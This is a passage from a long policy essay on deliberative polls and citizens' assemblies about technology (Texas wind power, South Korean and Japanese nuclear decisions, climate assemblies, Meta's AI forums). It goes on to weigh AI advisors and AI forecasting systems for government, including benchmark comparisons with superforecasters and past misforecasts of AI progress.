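The licensing example partly supports this. If one official puts the chance of harm at 20% and another at 60%, they should want opposite decisions, yet both could sign a memo that says harm is possible. Moving an estimate from 30% to 32% would not change the decision. The American readers' disagreement about what the same report implied is evidence that vague words can hide differences this large. Once the two officials can see that they disagree, they still have to find out whose estimate is closer to the truth, and it helps to know whose past forecasts were accurate. They may also find that their estimates differ because they want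 different decisions, in which case Sarewitz would expect them to argue about the numbers too.

The director also has courses to sell, and relies on experience when an experiment would be more convincing. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. A department could randomly select some of its meetings, ask participants to write down their probabilities before anyone spoke, and then check whether they asked for different evidence or reached different decisions than participants in the other meetings.

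## Whether informed citizens judge better and governments listen

Forecasters can estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm, but not how much risk the public would accept in return for its benefits. A deliberative poll can help estimate that, but only if the participants judge better at the end than at the start. Officials may still ignore the results.

### How a deliberative poll works

*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes the deliberative polls that eight electricity companies in and around Texas held between 1996 and 1998. For each poll, organisers interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 randomly chosen people by telephone and invited them to a meeting about how the company should supply electricity in future. They offered $50 for agreeing to come and another $100 to $150 for attending. A committee that included environmentalists, consumers,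 the oil industry and large industrial customers had to agree that the briefing papers were fair. At the meeting, participants talked in groups of 12 to 20 with a trained moderator and put questions to panels of experts with different views. At the end, they answered the same questionnaire again.

Few people accept such an invitation. In Texas, fewer than one in four interviewees came. Many people had already refused the interview, so participants made up only about 8% of those the organisers had tried to reach. They were slightly better educated and knew more about electricity than the interviewees who stayed at home. But the two groups differed significantly on only 6% of the policy questions, about as many as chance would produce.

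Organisers measure learning with a short factual quiz. Across the eight Texas polls, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 22 percentage points. But in Houston, the share of participants who knew which group of customers used the most electricity fell from 70% to 58%.

Some researchers also check whether people's views are consistent enough for a majority vote to produce a clear winner. Suppose a third of citizens hold each of these rankings of policies for a new technology:

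| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Ban | Limited trial | Full licence |
| Group B | Limited trial | Full licence | Ban |
| Group C | Full licence | Ban | Limited trial |

Two-thirds prefer a ban to a trial, two-thirds prefer a trial to a full licence, and two-thirds prefer a full licence to a ban. Whatever the government picks, a majority prefers another option, and the winner depends on the order of the votes. The problem disappears if Group C comes to see the trial as a compromise and ranks it second, because the trial then beats both alternatives. Discussion might help people agree on which options lie between which others.

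### Briefings, discussion and company

Between the two questionnaires, participants in a deliberative poll read, argue, listen to experts and eat together, so most such polls cannot show which of these changed their minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) isolated part of this process in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*. In March 2002 they brought together 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns to discuss two local issues: what to do with the airport, and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers had sent out briefing papers on both. In the first session, half of the small groups, picked at random, discussed the airport while the rest discussed tax sharing. Everyone then answered questions about both issues, when the two halves had done the same reading but discussed different issues.

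Discussing tax sharing changed opinions about it substantially. The researchers scored opinions from −1, for strongly wanting each town to keep its own revenue, to +1, for strongly preferring voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. People who had just discussed the issue had moved 0.31 towards sharing since their first interview, while those who had discussed the airport had hardly moved. Views also became more consistent, as measured by the largest share of people whose rankings all fit a single line from one extreme to the other, which would be two-thirds in the table above. That share rose by 21 percentage points among those who had discussed tax sharing and by 7 among the others.

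On the airport, both halves had become less keen on expansion, and the difference between them could easily have been chance. Most of that change seems to have happened before anyone arrived, while people were reading the papers and talking to family and friends. Farrar and colleagues think this is because the airport was already familiar. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles about it in the previous year but mentioned tax sharing only seven times. If they are right, organised discussion should matter most for technologies that few people have thought about. But each session included both expert panels and small groups, so the experiment cannot show which persuaded people.

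Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, looked for the cause of the changes at Europolis, the three-day poll of voters from across the European Union. He compared the 348 participants with 729 people who answered the same questions in April and August 2009 but did not attend. These were some of the average scores, on scales from 0 to 10:

| | Participants, April | Participants, August | Others, April | Others, August |
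|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |
| Feels European | 7.11 | 7.53 | 6.76 | 6.83 |

The changes were modest but still present about two months after the event. Sanders tested five explanations. The first was that the people who attended were unusual, but weighting them to resemble those who did not attend made little difference. The others were that participants learned more facts, had better discussions, gave in to the rest of their group, or found particular speakers or documents helpful. Sanders tested 72 relationships between these possible causes and the changes in opinion. Four were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those was in the opposite direction from his prediction.

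Sanders had to rely on participants' own ratings of their discussions, so he may have missed a real effect of good arguments. Rethink Priorities cites another analysis of Europolis, in which 28% of participants both gave a sophisticated reason for their views and listened respectfully. It is harder to attribute participants' feeling more European to argument, because the discussions were about immigration and climate change. Spending three friendly days with people from 26 other countries might have been enough to cause that change. The European Union had also paid for the event.

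Knowledge appears to have played a larger role in the Texas data, though not a consistent one. Luskin and colleagues compared people who started with the same opinion but differed in how much they knew at the end. On three of six topics, the better-informed people moved further in the direction of the overall shift. On two, knowledge made no clear difference. On the last, support for new fossil fuel plants rose overall but less among the better informed, so learning the facts in the quiz cannot explain that rise.

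Sometimes a single piece of information seems to matter more than hours of discussion. Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* describes an event at which 72 people from across the UK divided ten points among six ways of reforming political party funding. More public funding received 13% of the points at the start, 14% after expert videos and group discussion, and 22% after participants learned how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties. There was no comparison group, and the foreign examples always came last, so some of the final increase might have been a delayed effect of the discussion. But if examples are this persuasive, whoever chooses them can considerably influence the result.

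### Whether the new opinions are better

None of this shows that people's opinions improved. openDemocracy's *The problems of deliberative polls*, from a debate about an earlier EU-wide poll, criticises organisers for implying that deliberation leads to better opinions without putting that claim in a testable form.

Fishkin and his colleagues reply that an opinion is better if it is closer to what a person would think after considering everything relevant. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which Fishkin co-wrote, treats deliberation as a matter of degree. In the unattainable ideal, people hear and answer every argument and nobody pressures anyone else. Everyday political talk is near the other end of the scale, so a weekend of balanced discussion can be an improvement without being perfect. Farrar and colleagues likewise argue that the resulting views deserve respect because people know what they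 are supporting and why.

This reply works if a good decision is one that people reach by a good process. A participant who still holds her view after hearing the case against it has more claim to be judging well than before. But this standard assumes that the weekend helps people consider the issue more fully, when the organisers' choice of experts and examples might instead sway them. The Texas polls offer some reassurance, because they used 231 experts, most of whom appeared only once, and opinion still tended to move in the same direction from one poll to the next. One or two charming speakers are therefore unlikely to have caused the shifts, although a bias that all the polls shared could have.

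The reply also leaves out results. After Texan participants learned that relying heavily on renewable energy would be expensive and might make the supply less reliable, fewer of them gave it top priority. That was reasonable in the 1990s, when they could not have known that wind power would become far cheaper. It would therefore be unfair to judge deliberation by its results alone, but without any results it is hard to say how much better the informed opinions were.

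### Texas and wind power

The Texas polls are probably the best-known case of a government listening to informed citizens about technology. They had an unusual advantage, because state rules already required electricity companies to consult the public before building or buying new sources of power. According to The University of Texas at Austin (1998), the regulator told the companies to consult scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to learn about the issue first. Each company had to submit its results with its plans. The regulator's commissioners also sat on panels at most of the meetings, so they heard customers weigh the options.

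The results were less favourable to renewable energy than the polls' reputation suggests. This table shows average support for four options in the first three polls, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after deliberation:

| | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using electricity more efficiently | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Building fossil fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
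| Buying power from elsewhere | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Using renewable energy | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |

Renewable energy was the only option that lost support, although it started from a high level, but people became more willing to pay for it. Across the eight polls, the share who would pay something extra each month for goals such as more wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. The environmental group EDF reported that in Houston, the share who wanted their company to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%. Participants seem to have decided that renewables could not supply everything, but that some renewable power was worth a few dollars a month. A company could have cited these results to support building either a wind farm or a gas plant.

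Several companies chose wind. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that one of them, Central Power and Light, later had to defend a plan to charge each customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a new wind farm. The company consulted the people who had attended its poll more than a year earlier, and they approved of the charge. In 1999 the state legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, companies had built more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity in Texas, most of it wind.

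The polls may have helped by changing the regulator's mind. According to the Texas Tribune (2013), they unexpectedly gave Pat Wood, who chaired the state's Public Utility Commission, an "epiphany" about renewable energy. Wood later said he had not started out as a "Tree Hugger" but had become convinced that many customers wanted renewable power.

But Wood's boss, Governor George W. Bush, already wanted wind power too. According to The Texas Tribune, Bush told Wood "we like wind" in early 1996, before the first poll at the end of May. MasterResource, a free-market blog that opposes subsidies for wind, credits the 1999 requirement to lobbying by Enron, an energy company that owned a wind business. Wind also made economic sense, because Texas has plenty of it, turbines were getting cheaper, and bids for new wind projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. The National Civic League's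 *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* points out that ranchers and oil producers realised they could make money from wind.

Lehr and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the polls, accept that it would be "disingenuous" to give the polls all the credit. The polls most plausibly influenced the companies' first plans, which came soon afterwards and had to take customers' views into account. They are less certain to have influenced the boom that followed, which might well have happened without them. Political support for renewables did not last. Axios' *The politics of renewable energy in Texas* (2023) reports that the legislature excluded renewable projects from the state's biggest incentive programme that year.

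### Nuclear power in South Korea and Japan

South Korea ran a harder test in 2017, when the government asked a panel of citizens to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were already nearly 30% complete. The new president, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned on cancelling them, but the government suspended work and promised to respect the panel's decision. The panel's 471 members studied the issue for about a month and then met for three days.

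In the first survey, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to cancel them and 35.8% had not decided. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to finish them and 40.5% to cancel them. Among people with an opinion, support for finishing them rose only slightly, from 57% to 59.5%, because on balance the undecided split in much the same way as everyone else. Deliberation seems to have helped people make up their minds more than it changed the balance of opinion, although individual switches in opposite directions cannot be seen in these totals.

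The government accepted the result, even though it contradicted one of the president's promises, and restarted construction within days. None of the forecasting projects influenced a decision as much.

A sceptic could still explain this by what Moon stood to gain. Cancelling the reactors as he had promised would have wasted a great deal of money, and the panel let him break that promise without taking all the blame. It also gave the government something it wanted, because 53% of members said the country should rely less on nuclear power in the long run. Ministers cited this when they went ahead with plans to phase out nuclear power. But these incentives existed largely because the government had publicly promised to follow the verdict. If the panel had voted the other way, the same promise would have pushed the government to cancel.

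Japan's government had consulted its citizens about nuclear power five years earlier, after the Fukushima disaster. In the summer of 2012 it asked whether nuclear plants should supply none of the country's electricity in 2030, about 15%, or 20 to 25%. It held public hearings, invited written comments and commissioned a deliberative poll of 285 people. Support for using no nuclear power rose from 32.6% in the initial telephone survey to 41.1% when participants arrived at the meeting and 46.7% when they left. More than half of the increase came before the meeting, as it did with New Haven's airport, which was also constantly in the news.

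In September the government announced that it would aim to end nuclear power during the 2030s. It is hard to say how much the poll contributed, because large street protests and most of the written comments had demanded the same thing. After objections from business groups and areas that hosted nuclear facilities, the cabinet did not formally adopt the whole strategy. The governing party lost an election in December, and the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, abandoned the goal. By 2014 nuclear power was officially an important part of Japan's energy supply again.

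The main differences between the three cases were:

| | Texas, 1996–98 | South Korea, 2017 | Japan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 170 to 232 in each of eight polls | 471 | 285 |
| Tie to a decision | Companies had to report the results with their plans | The government promised to follow the verdict | The poll was one of several consultations |
| Did the result suit those in power? | Mostly | Not on the two reactors | Partly, but not the next government |
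| What happened | Some companies invested in wind, and a law later required renewables | The government finished the reactors | The next government dropped the goal |

Linking citizens' judgments firmly to a decision seems to have helped in Texas and South Korea. Of the three cases, only South Korea produced a result that clearly went against the government's stated plan, and its government had also made the strongest commitment to follow the result.

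The kind of decision may have mattered as much as the promise. South Korea's government could carry out the panel's verdict at once by sending the builders back to work, and each month of construction made the verdict more expensive to reverse. Japan's goal needed the support of every government for the next 20 years or so, and a promise by the cabinet to follow the poll would not have bound Abe. Citizens' advice about a technology may therefore last longer when the government can act on it before the next election.

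### Climate assemblies

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often governments listen, because people tend to forget the panels that had no effect. Climate assemblies allow a broader comparison. They usually bring together 80 to 200 randomly selected citizens, often over several weekends, and end with recommendations instead of a questionnaire.

*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) summarises research that Pfeffer and colleagues completed in 2025 on citizens' assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin. They compared 488 of the assemblies' recommendations with government policy. About two-thirds were more ambitious than the policy, and only one was less ambitious. This does not show that the citizens judged better than ministers. Organisers had asked the citizens for ways to tackle climate change, so they had little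 reason to suggest doing less. Ministers also have to find the money and weigh other goals.

The researchers then tried to work out what each government would have done without the assembly, using more than 400 documents as well as interviews and surveys of experts, including officials who worked on the policies. In France, about a third of the recommendations affected decisions, though often only after the government weakened them. The researchers found no effect from three of the other assemblies and very little from two.

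When recommendations had an effect, they mostly added to an existing plan or helped it proceed. A few introduced new ideas or broke a deadlock, for example by strengthening one ministry against another. The researchers found no case in which a recommendation stopped a government's plan or fundamentally changed its position. This is close to what the sceptics would predict, and it makes South Korea's decision on its reactors look exceptional.

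France was different because its president gave the assembly unusual power. He promised to send its proposals to parliament or a referendum "without filter", and lawyers helped the citizens write them in a form legislators could adopt. The promise attracted journalists and campaigners, who attacked the government whenever it weakened or dropped a proposal. As a result, the assembly with the most influence also had the worst reputation for being ignored. Public complaints that a government has not listened are thus weak evidence that a panel had no effect.

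Politicians might also use an assembly to win support for something unpopular. Pfeffer and colleagues tested this in surveys in the United States and Germany by telling people that different groups had endorsed a carbon tax. When the tax was costly for households, an endorsement from a citizens' panel raised support, but no more than one from the government or an environmental group. Scientists were more persuasive. A government that only wants to persuade voters could therefore do without an assembly.

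### Deliberative polls about AI

Deliberative polls about AI have produced plenty of information about what people want, but much less about whether anyone acts on it. In Norway, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, asked citizens about using AI in decisions on where to settle refugees, how to run a welfare-to-work programme, and whether to grant parole. According to CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory, participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The study had a control group, so a general change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the result.

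Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which information divided people with different values, gave little reason to expect this result. The Norwegian participants may have responded differently because they had much more time and could discuss what they learned. But greater support does not necessarily mean better judgement. Whether an AI system should help to decide on parole depends on how often it is wrong, who suffers from its mistakes, and how well the people it would assist decide without it. Governments that hope to automate their services would welcome greater support, so the result does not show whether they would listen to citizens who turned against a use of AI.

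Companies have sponsored larger polls. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with Stanford on a forum about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part. Meta's later forum on generative AI involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met by video in 166 small groups, with software moderating the discussion, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Each country also had a control group.

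The second forum covered ten basic questions about chatbots, such as which sources they should use, whether they should seem human, and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Participants came to see AI more positively, especially those who had known little about it. The views of AI users and non-users also moved closer together.

When Stanford announced these results, it did not name anything Meta had changed or promised to change because of them. Meta may have used the answers privately, as governments may have done with forecasts. But unlike the Texas companies, Meta had no regulator waiting to see how its plans reflected the results. The questions listed in the announcement also concern how chatbots should behave, not whether Meta should build more powerful ones or how quickly.

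Some of the answers could still have been inconvenient for Meta. One question was whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their replies, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising that relies on such data. If Meta had published its intended policy on each of the ten questions before the forum, and its actual policy a year later, outsiders could have seen whether it ever followed the public's advice when doing so went against its interests.

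## What AI advisors could supply

Governments have never had enough people who can advise them well. A typical Office of Technology Assessment study took up to two years and cost about $500,000, and a citizen panel needs hundreds of people to spend a weekend on it. Some researchers hope that AI advisors will end this shortage. These are AI systems that supply forecasts, analysis or recommendations to people who still make the decisions. A few researchers also expect officials to find such advice much harder to ignore.

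### When ignoring advice looks like misconduct

Carl Shulman, who studies how very capable AI could change society, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that an official can now choose badly and keep her job because nobody can show that the choice was unreasonable. Similarly, a journalist who invents an interview gets fired, but one who reports selectively usually does not, since people disagree about how much selectivity is acceptable. Shulman thinks that if AI advisors had a long public record of being right, rejecting their advice would be more clearly unreasonable, and so more like inventing an interview.

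His main example is Covid-19. The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, and he thinks spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. That holds if such a pandemic has at least a 1% chance of starting in any year and the money would stop it. In Wuhan, local officials had reasons to play down the first cases. With an honest advisor, an official could have raised the alarm and pointed to the advice if anyone blamed him, and national leaders would have seen how much an uncontrolled outbreak might harm them. In the United States, the public health agency's test was faulty, and the agency stopped other laboratories from using theirs. An advisor could have told the president how the delay in testing would affect his chances of re-election.

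The US government also paid companies to make vaccines before trials had finished. Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much, but politicians feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed. If everyone could read the advisor's estimate that spending more was best, a politician who approved the spending could cite the advice, and one who refused would have to explain why.

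This argument accepts much of what the sceptics say about interests. Shulman expects public advice to change what voters blame officials for, but he does not expect officials to become more public-spirited.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is competitive, and that the president's opponents might have asked their own advisors how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that most people would find this horrible if they could see it happening, and that even 5% of voters taking AI advice seriously could decide an election. He also thinks leaders could use systems that their allies had built or checked, so they would not have to trust a rival's. But if each party has its own advisor and the advisors disagree, rejecting one of them is no longer obvious misconduct. Shulman's best guess is that honest systems would largely agree on the facts, though he worries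 that some people will prefer advisors that protect their existing beliefs.

The advice would also have to be very accurate before voters could judge an official by a single decision. Suppose 30% of technologies are harmful, and the minister who licenses them overrules a "harmful" verdict from a source that is right 80% of the time about both harmful and safe technologies. The technology would turn out to be safe in 37% of such cases, making the minister look wise. If the source were right 95% of the time, that share would fall to 11%. She could also accept the advisor's probability but say that she weighs the harm differently, and no record of accurate forecasts would show that she was wrong.

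### A warning that rivals could share

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, applies a similar hope to the dangers of AI itself. He worries about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. He argues that AI advisors would warn against this if it really was dangerous, as long as they reasoned well, people trusted them, and they shared enough of their methods for people to trust each other's advisors too.

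In one of his scenarios, everyone in the world has such an advisor. People learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled acceleration and that everyone else is learning the same thing, so a large majority demands a halt. In the other scenario, rival governments get equally good strategic advice and discover an agreement that would suit them all.

The second scenario depends on what kind of rivalry it is. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or race ahead, and each gets these results:

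| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A country does best to pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause too. So two countries that would both rather pause can end up racing because neither trusts the other. AI advisors that both sides trusted could get them out of this race.

Now suppose racing while the rival pauses is worth 4 instead of 2. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and an honest advisor would have to say so. A warning could still help if leaders had valued victory at 4 only because they underestimated the danger, and lowered that value to 2 when they learned more. Otherwise the countries would need a way to catch and punish cheating. Goldhaber expects advisors to help with that too, by suggesting hardware and institutions that make an agreement verifiable.

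Better information could also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the average chance of disaster can rise when teams learn each other's capabilities. Goldhaber wants advisors to make sure decision-makers know "the state of play", which would presumably include how close their rivals are.

He acknowledges that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks, and that many groups will advertise truthful AI whether or not they have built it. He also worries that trustworthy advisors might take longer to build than cleverer ones, in which case the warning would come too late. He insists that nobody should design an advisor to recommend a pause, because people would have no reason to trust a conclusion its developers had chosen beforehand.

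### Experts for legislatures

Špecián's more modest proposal, in *Machine Advisors* (2024), is that language models could replace the human experts who advise democratic assemblies. Good experts are scarce, particularly in poorer countries. Assemblies have to find and book them, and academic careers often reward obscure research over public service. A model is available at any hour and can talk to every legislator at once.

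Špecián thinks legislators would also understand a model's advice more easily. They could ask it to explain a technical point in everyday language and keep asking until they got to what mattered for the decision. A bill on AI may raise questions of computer science, economics and law, and few human experts will try to answer all three kinds.

Human experts may also stand to gain from the advice they give, which was Senator Bartlett's complaint about the scientists who advised Congress. A language model has no career to advance, but the company that trained it has interests. Shulman himself imagines someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that favours OpenAI. Špecián adds that accuracy is only part of good advice, because anyone who summarises a subject has to decide what to emphasise, and a model's emphasis may reflect values that the assembly does not share. He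 suggests having models argue against each other in front of legislators, who would then debate and vote as usual.

More expertise would help an assembly that can't find any. It would do less for the US Congress as Boehlert described it in 2006, which often had sound analysis but lacked the will to act on it.

### Cheaper, faster and easier to question

The clearest gains are in cost and speed. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a FutureSearch system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with its reasons and 212 cited sources. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks per question.

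A rough report that arrives in time can be worth more than a perfect one that comes late, as in the licensing example. An AI advisor that answers within the hour could help a committee on the day it amends a bill, which the Office of Technology Assessment could rarely do.

Low cost also lets officials ask more questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability is hard to use in a decision, because people also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and says that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Samotin and colleagues interviewed officials and analysts, many of whom wanted to know how a forecast had been made. A machine can at least offer an explanation whenever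 someone asks.

A government could also let an AI advisor read confidential papers. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar restricted its forecasters to public information, but an agency could run a model on its own secure network and give it intelligence reports or AI companies' unpublished safety tests. This might be especially useful for AI policy, since companies hold so much of the evidence. But keeping the advice secret would weaken Shulman's argument, because voters can't punish a minister for ignoring advice they aren't allowed to see.

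Finally, AI systems can make enough forecasts to establish a track record. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what a public record might look like. It lists probabilities from three AI systems, with their reasons, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and it keeps questions on display after they resolve. But developers replace their models every few months, so part of any system's record comes from earlier models.

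None of this gives anyone in government the job of acting on the answer, and agencies made so little use of earlier forecasts partly because nobody had that job. Officials might also lose something by handing the work to AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. Tetlock's research suggests that taking part in a forecasting tournament makes people less polarised, but reading a machine's forecast may not have the same effect.

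### How accurate the forecasts are

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and AI systems on a scale where a forecaster gets 100 for being certain and right every time, and 50 for answering 50% to every question. According to Harford, superforecasters typically score 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general-purpose language models score a little over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

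The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

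Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters can see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) calculates that someone who just repeated that price would score about 70.9 on these questions. By August 2026, 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the price and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and only 51.5 without it. More specialised systems can search for news and probably rely less on the price, but a ministry with a new question about AI policy will often have no market to consult.

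Some companies say their systems beat the markets. One founder told Alexander that his had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention their results.

Metaculus runs a comparison in which the bots cannot copy the people. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, with the professionals' answers hidden. There were 99 shared questions in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question for every season so far, where zero would mean a draw:

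| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. Confirming even the spring's larger lead would take roughly 800 questions, if scores varied as much as they did that season. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so a ministry that bought the wrong system could get much worse forecasts than these results suggest.

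The Metaculus Cup is an open contest between people and machines. De Neufville noted that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won. Rankings in these cups favour entrants who answer many questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring cup, but also 33rd out of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Answering more questions may explain a mediocre bot's place in the top 3%, but it can't explain a win.

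So on questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

### The questions that AI policy raises

The Metaculus questions in spring 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. By contrast, a government deciding whether to license advanced AI systems wants to know what would happen under each policy, often over ten years or more.

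That requires conditional forecasts, one for each policy. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and did not seem to fully understand the idea. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. The institute was working on a better test.

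Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about what its policy would do. Suppose a strict AI safety law would halve the risk of a disaster, but governments mostly pass such laws when they have already seen alarming signs. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the numbers might be:

| | Futures with the law | Disasters | Futures without the law | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
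| Alarming signs | 1,600 | 160 | 400 | 80 |
| No alarming signs | 800 | 8 | 7,200 | 144 |
| Total | 2,400 | 168 | 7,600 | 224 |

In each of the first two rows, the law cuts the risk of disaster in half. But the overall chance of disaster is 7% with the law and about 3% without it, so a minister who read only those two figures would conclude that the law was dangerous.

The remedy is to ask about each row separately. Real decisions involve more than one such factor, and ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but a machine could do it for about $8,000, at $8 each. The answer would still be wrong if the list left out an important factor. At least one company already tries something like this, Alexander says, but nobody has studied how well it works. To find out, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can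 reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A government can't replay decisions, so nobody can score the forecasts for the policies it rejected.

Long-term forecasts are also hard to check because their outcomes are years away. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that superforecasters were an imperfect fit for long-term questions, and short contests can't show whether AI systems are a better fit. When Alexander put his question about colds in 2040 to a second AI system, its estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. Their agreement with the first system's 7% is reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know for 14 years.

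Even then, perhaps nobody will know whether a forecast was right. The first system's answer included the caveat that the United States does not routinely count colds, and the superforecaster's answer depended on an ambiguity in the question's wording. Many questions about AI are much vaguer. A legislature may care whether AI has made people too dependent on a few companies, but nobody can score a forecast about that until someone decides how to measure it. Officials who want a forecaster with a proven record will be tempted to ask about whatever is easy to measure, which was also a complaint about the American tournaments.

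### The record on AI progress

AI forecasters have had good results, except in predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In September OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

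Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions by different groups, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. These were some of the misses:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
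| Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd expected 23% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The median AI researcher in a 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

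Todd had been more optimistic about the two tests than most other forecasters. He blames his errors partly on not knowing whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Many of these misses may therefore share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence of bad judgement than their number suggests. Forecasters also did better on the wider economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Some experts told Alexander they did not think forecasters had a special problem with AI.

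The people who foresaw AI's technical progress have been less accurate about its politics and social effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 prediction. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI agents. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, and neither happened as he had predicted. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he worked on, has been roughly right about the technology but wrong that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026. Nardo thinks politics and international relations will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and nobody can predict those by extrapolating trends.

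Governments have no obvious forecaster to trust on AI. Superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress, while Kokotajlo did well on AI but worse on politics. The new AI forecasting systems have matched the best human forecasters on general questions, but seem to have made the same mistakes about AI progress. A good overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well a forecaster will predict AI, and officials should ask how the forecaster has done on questions like their own.

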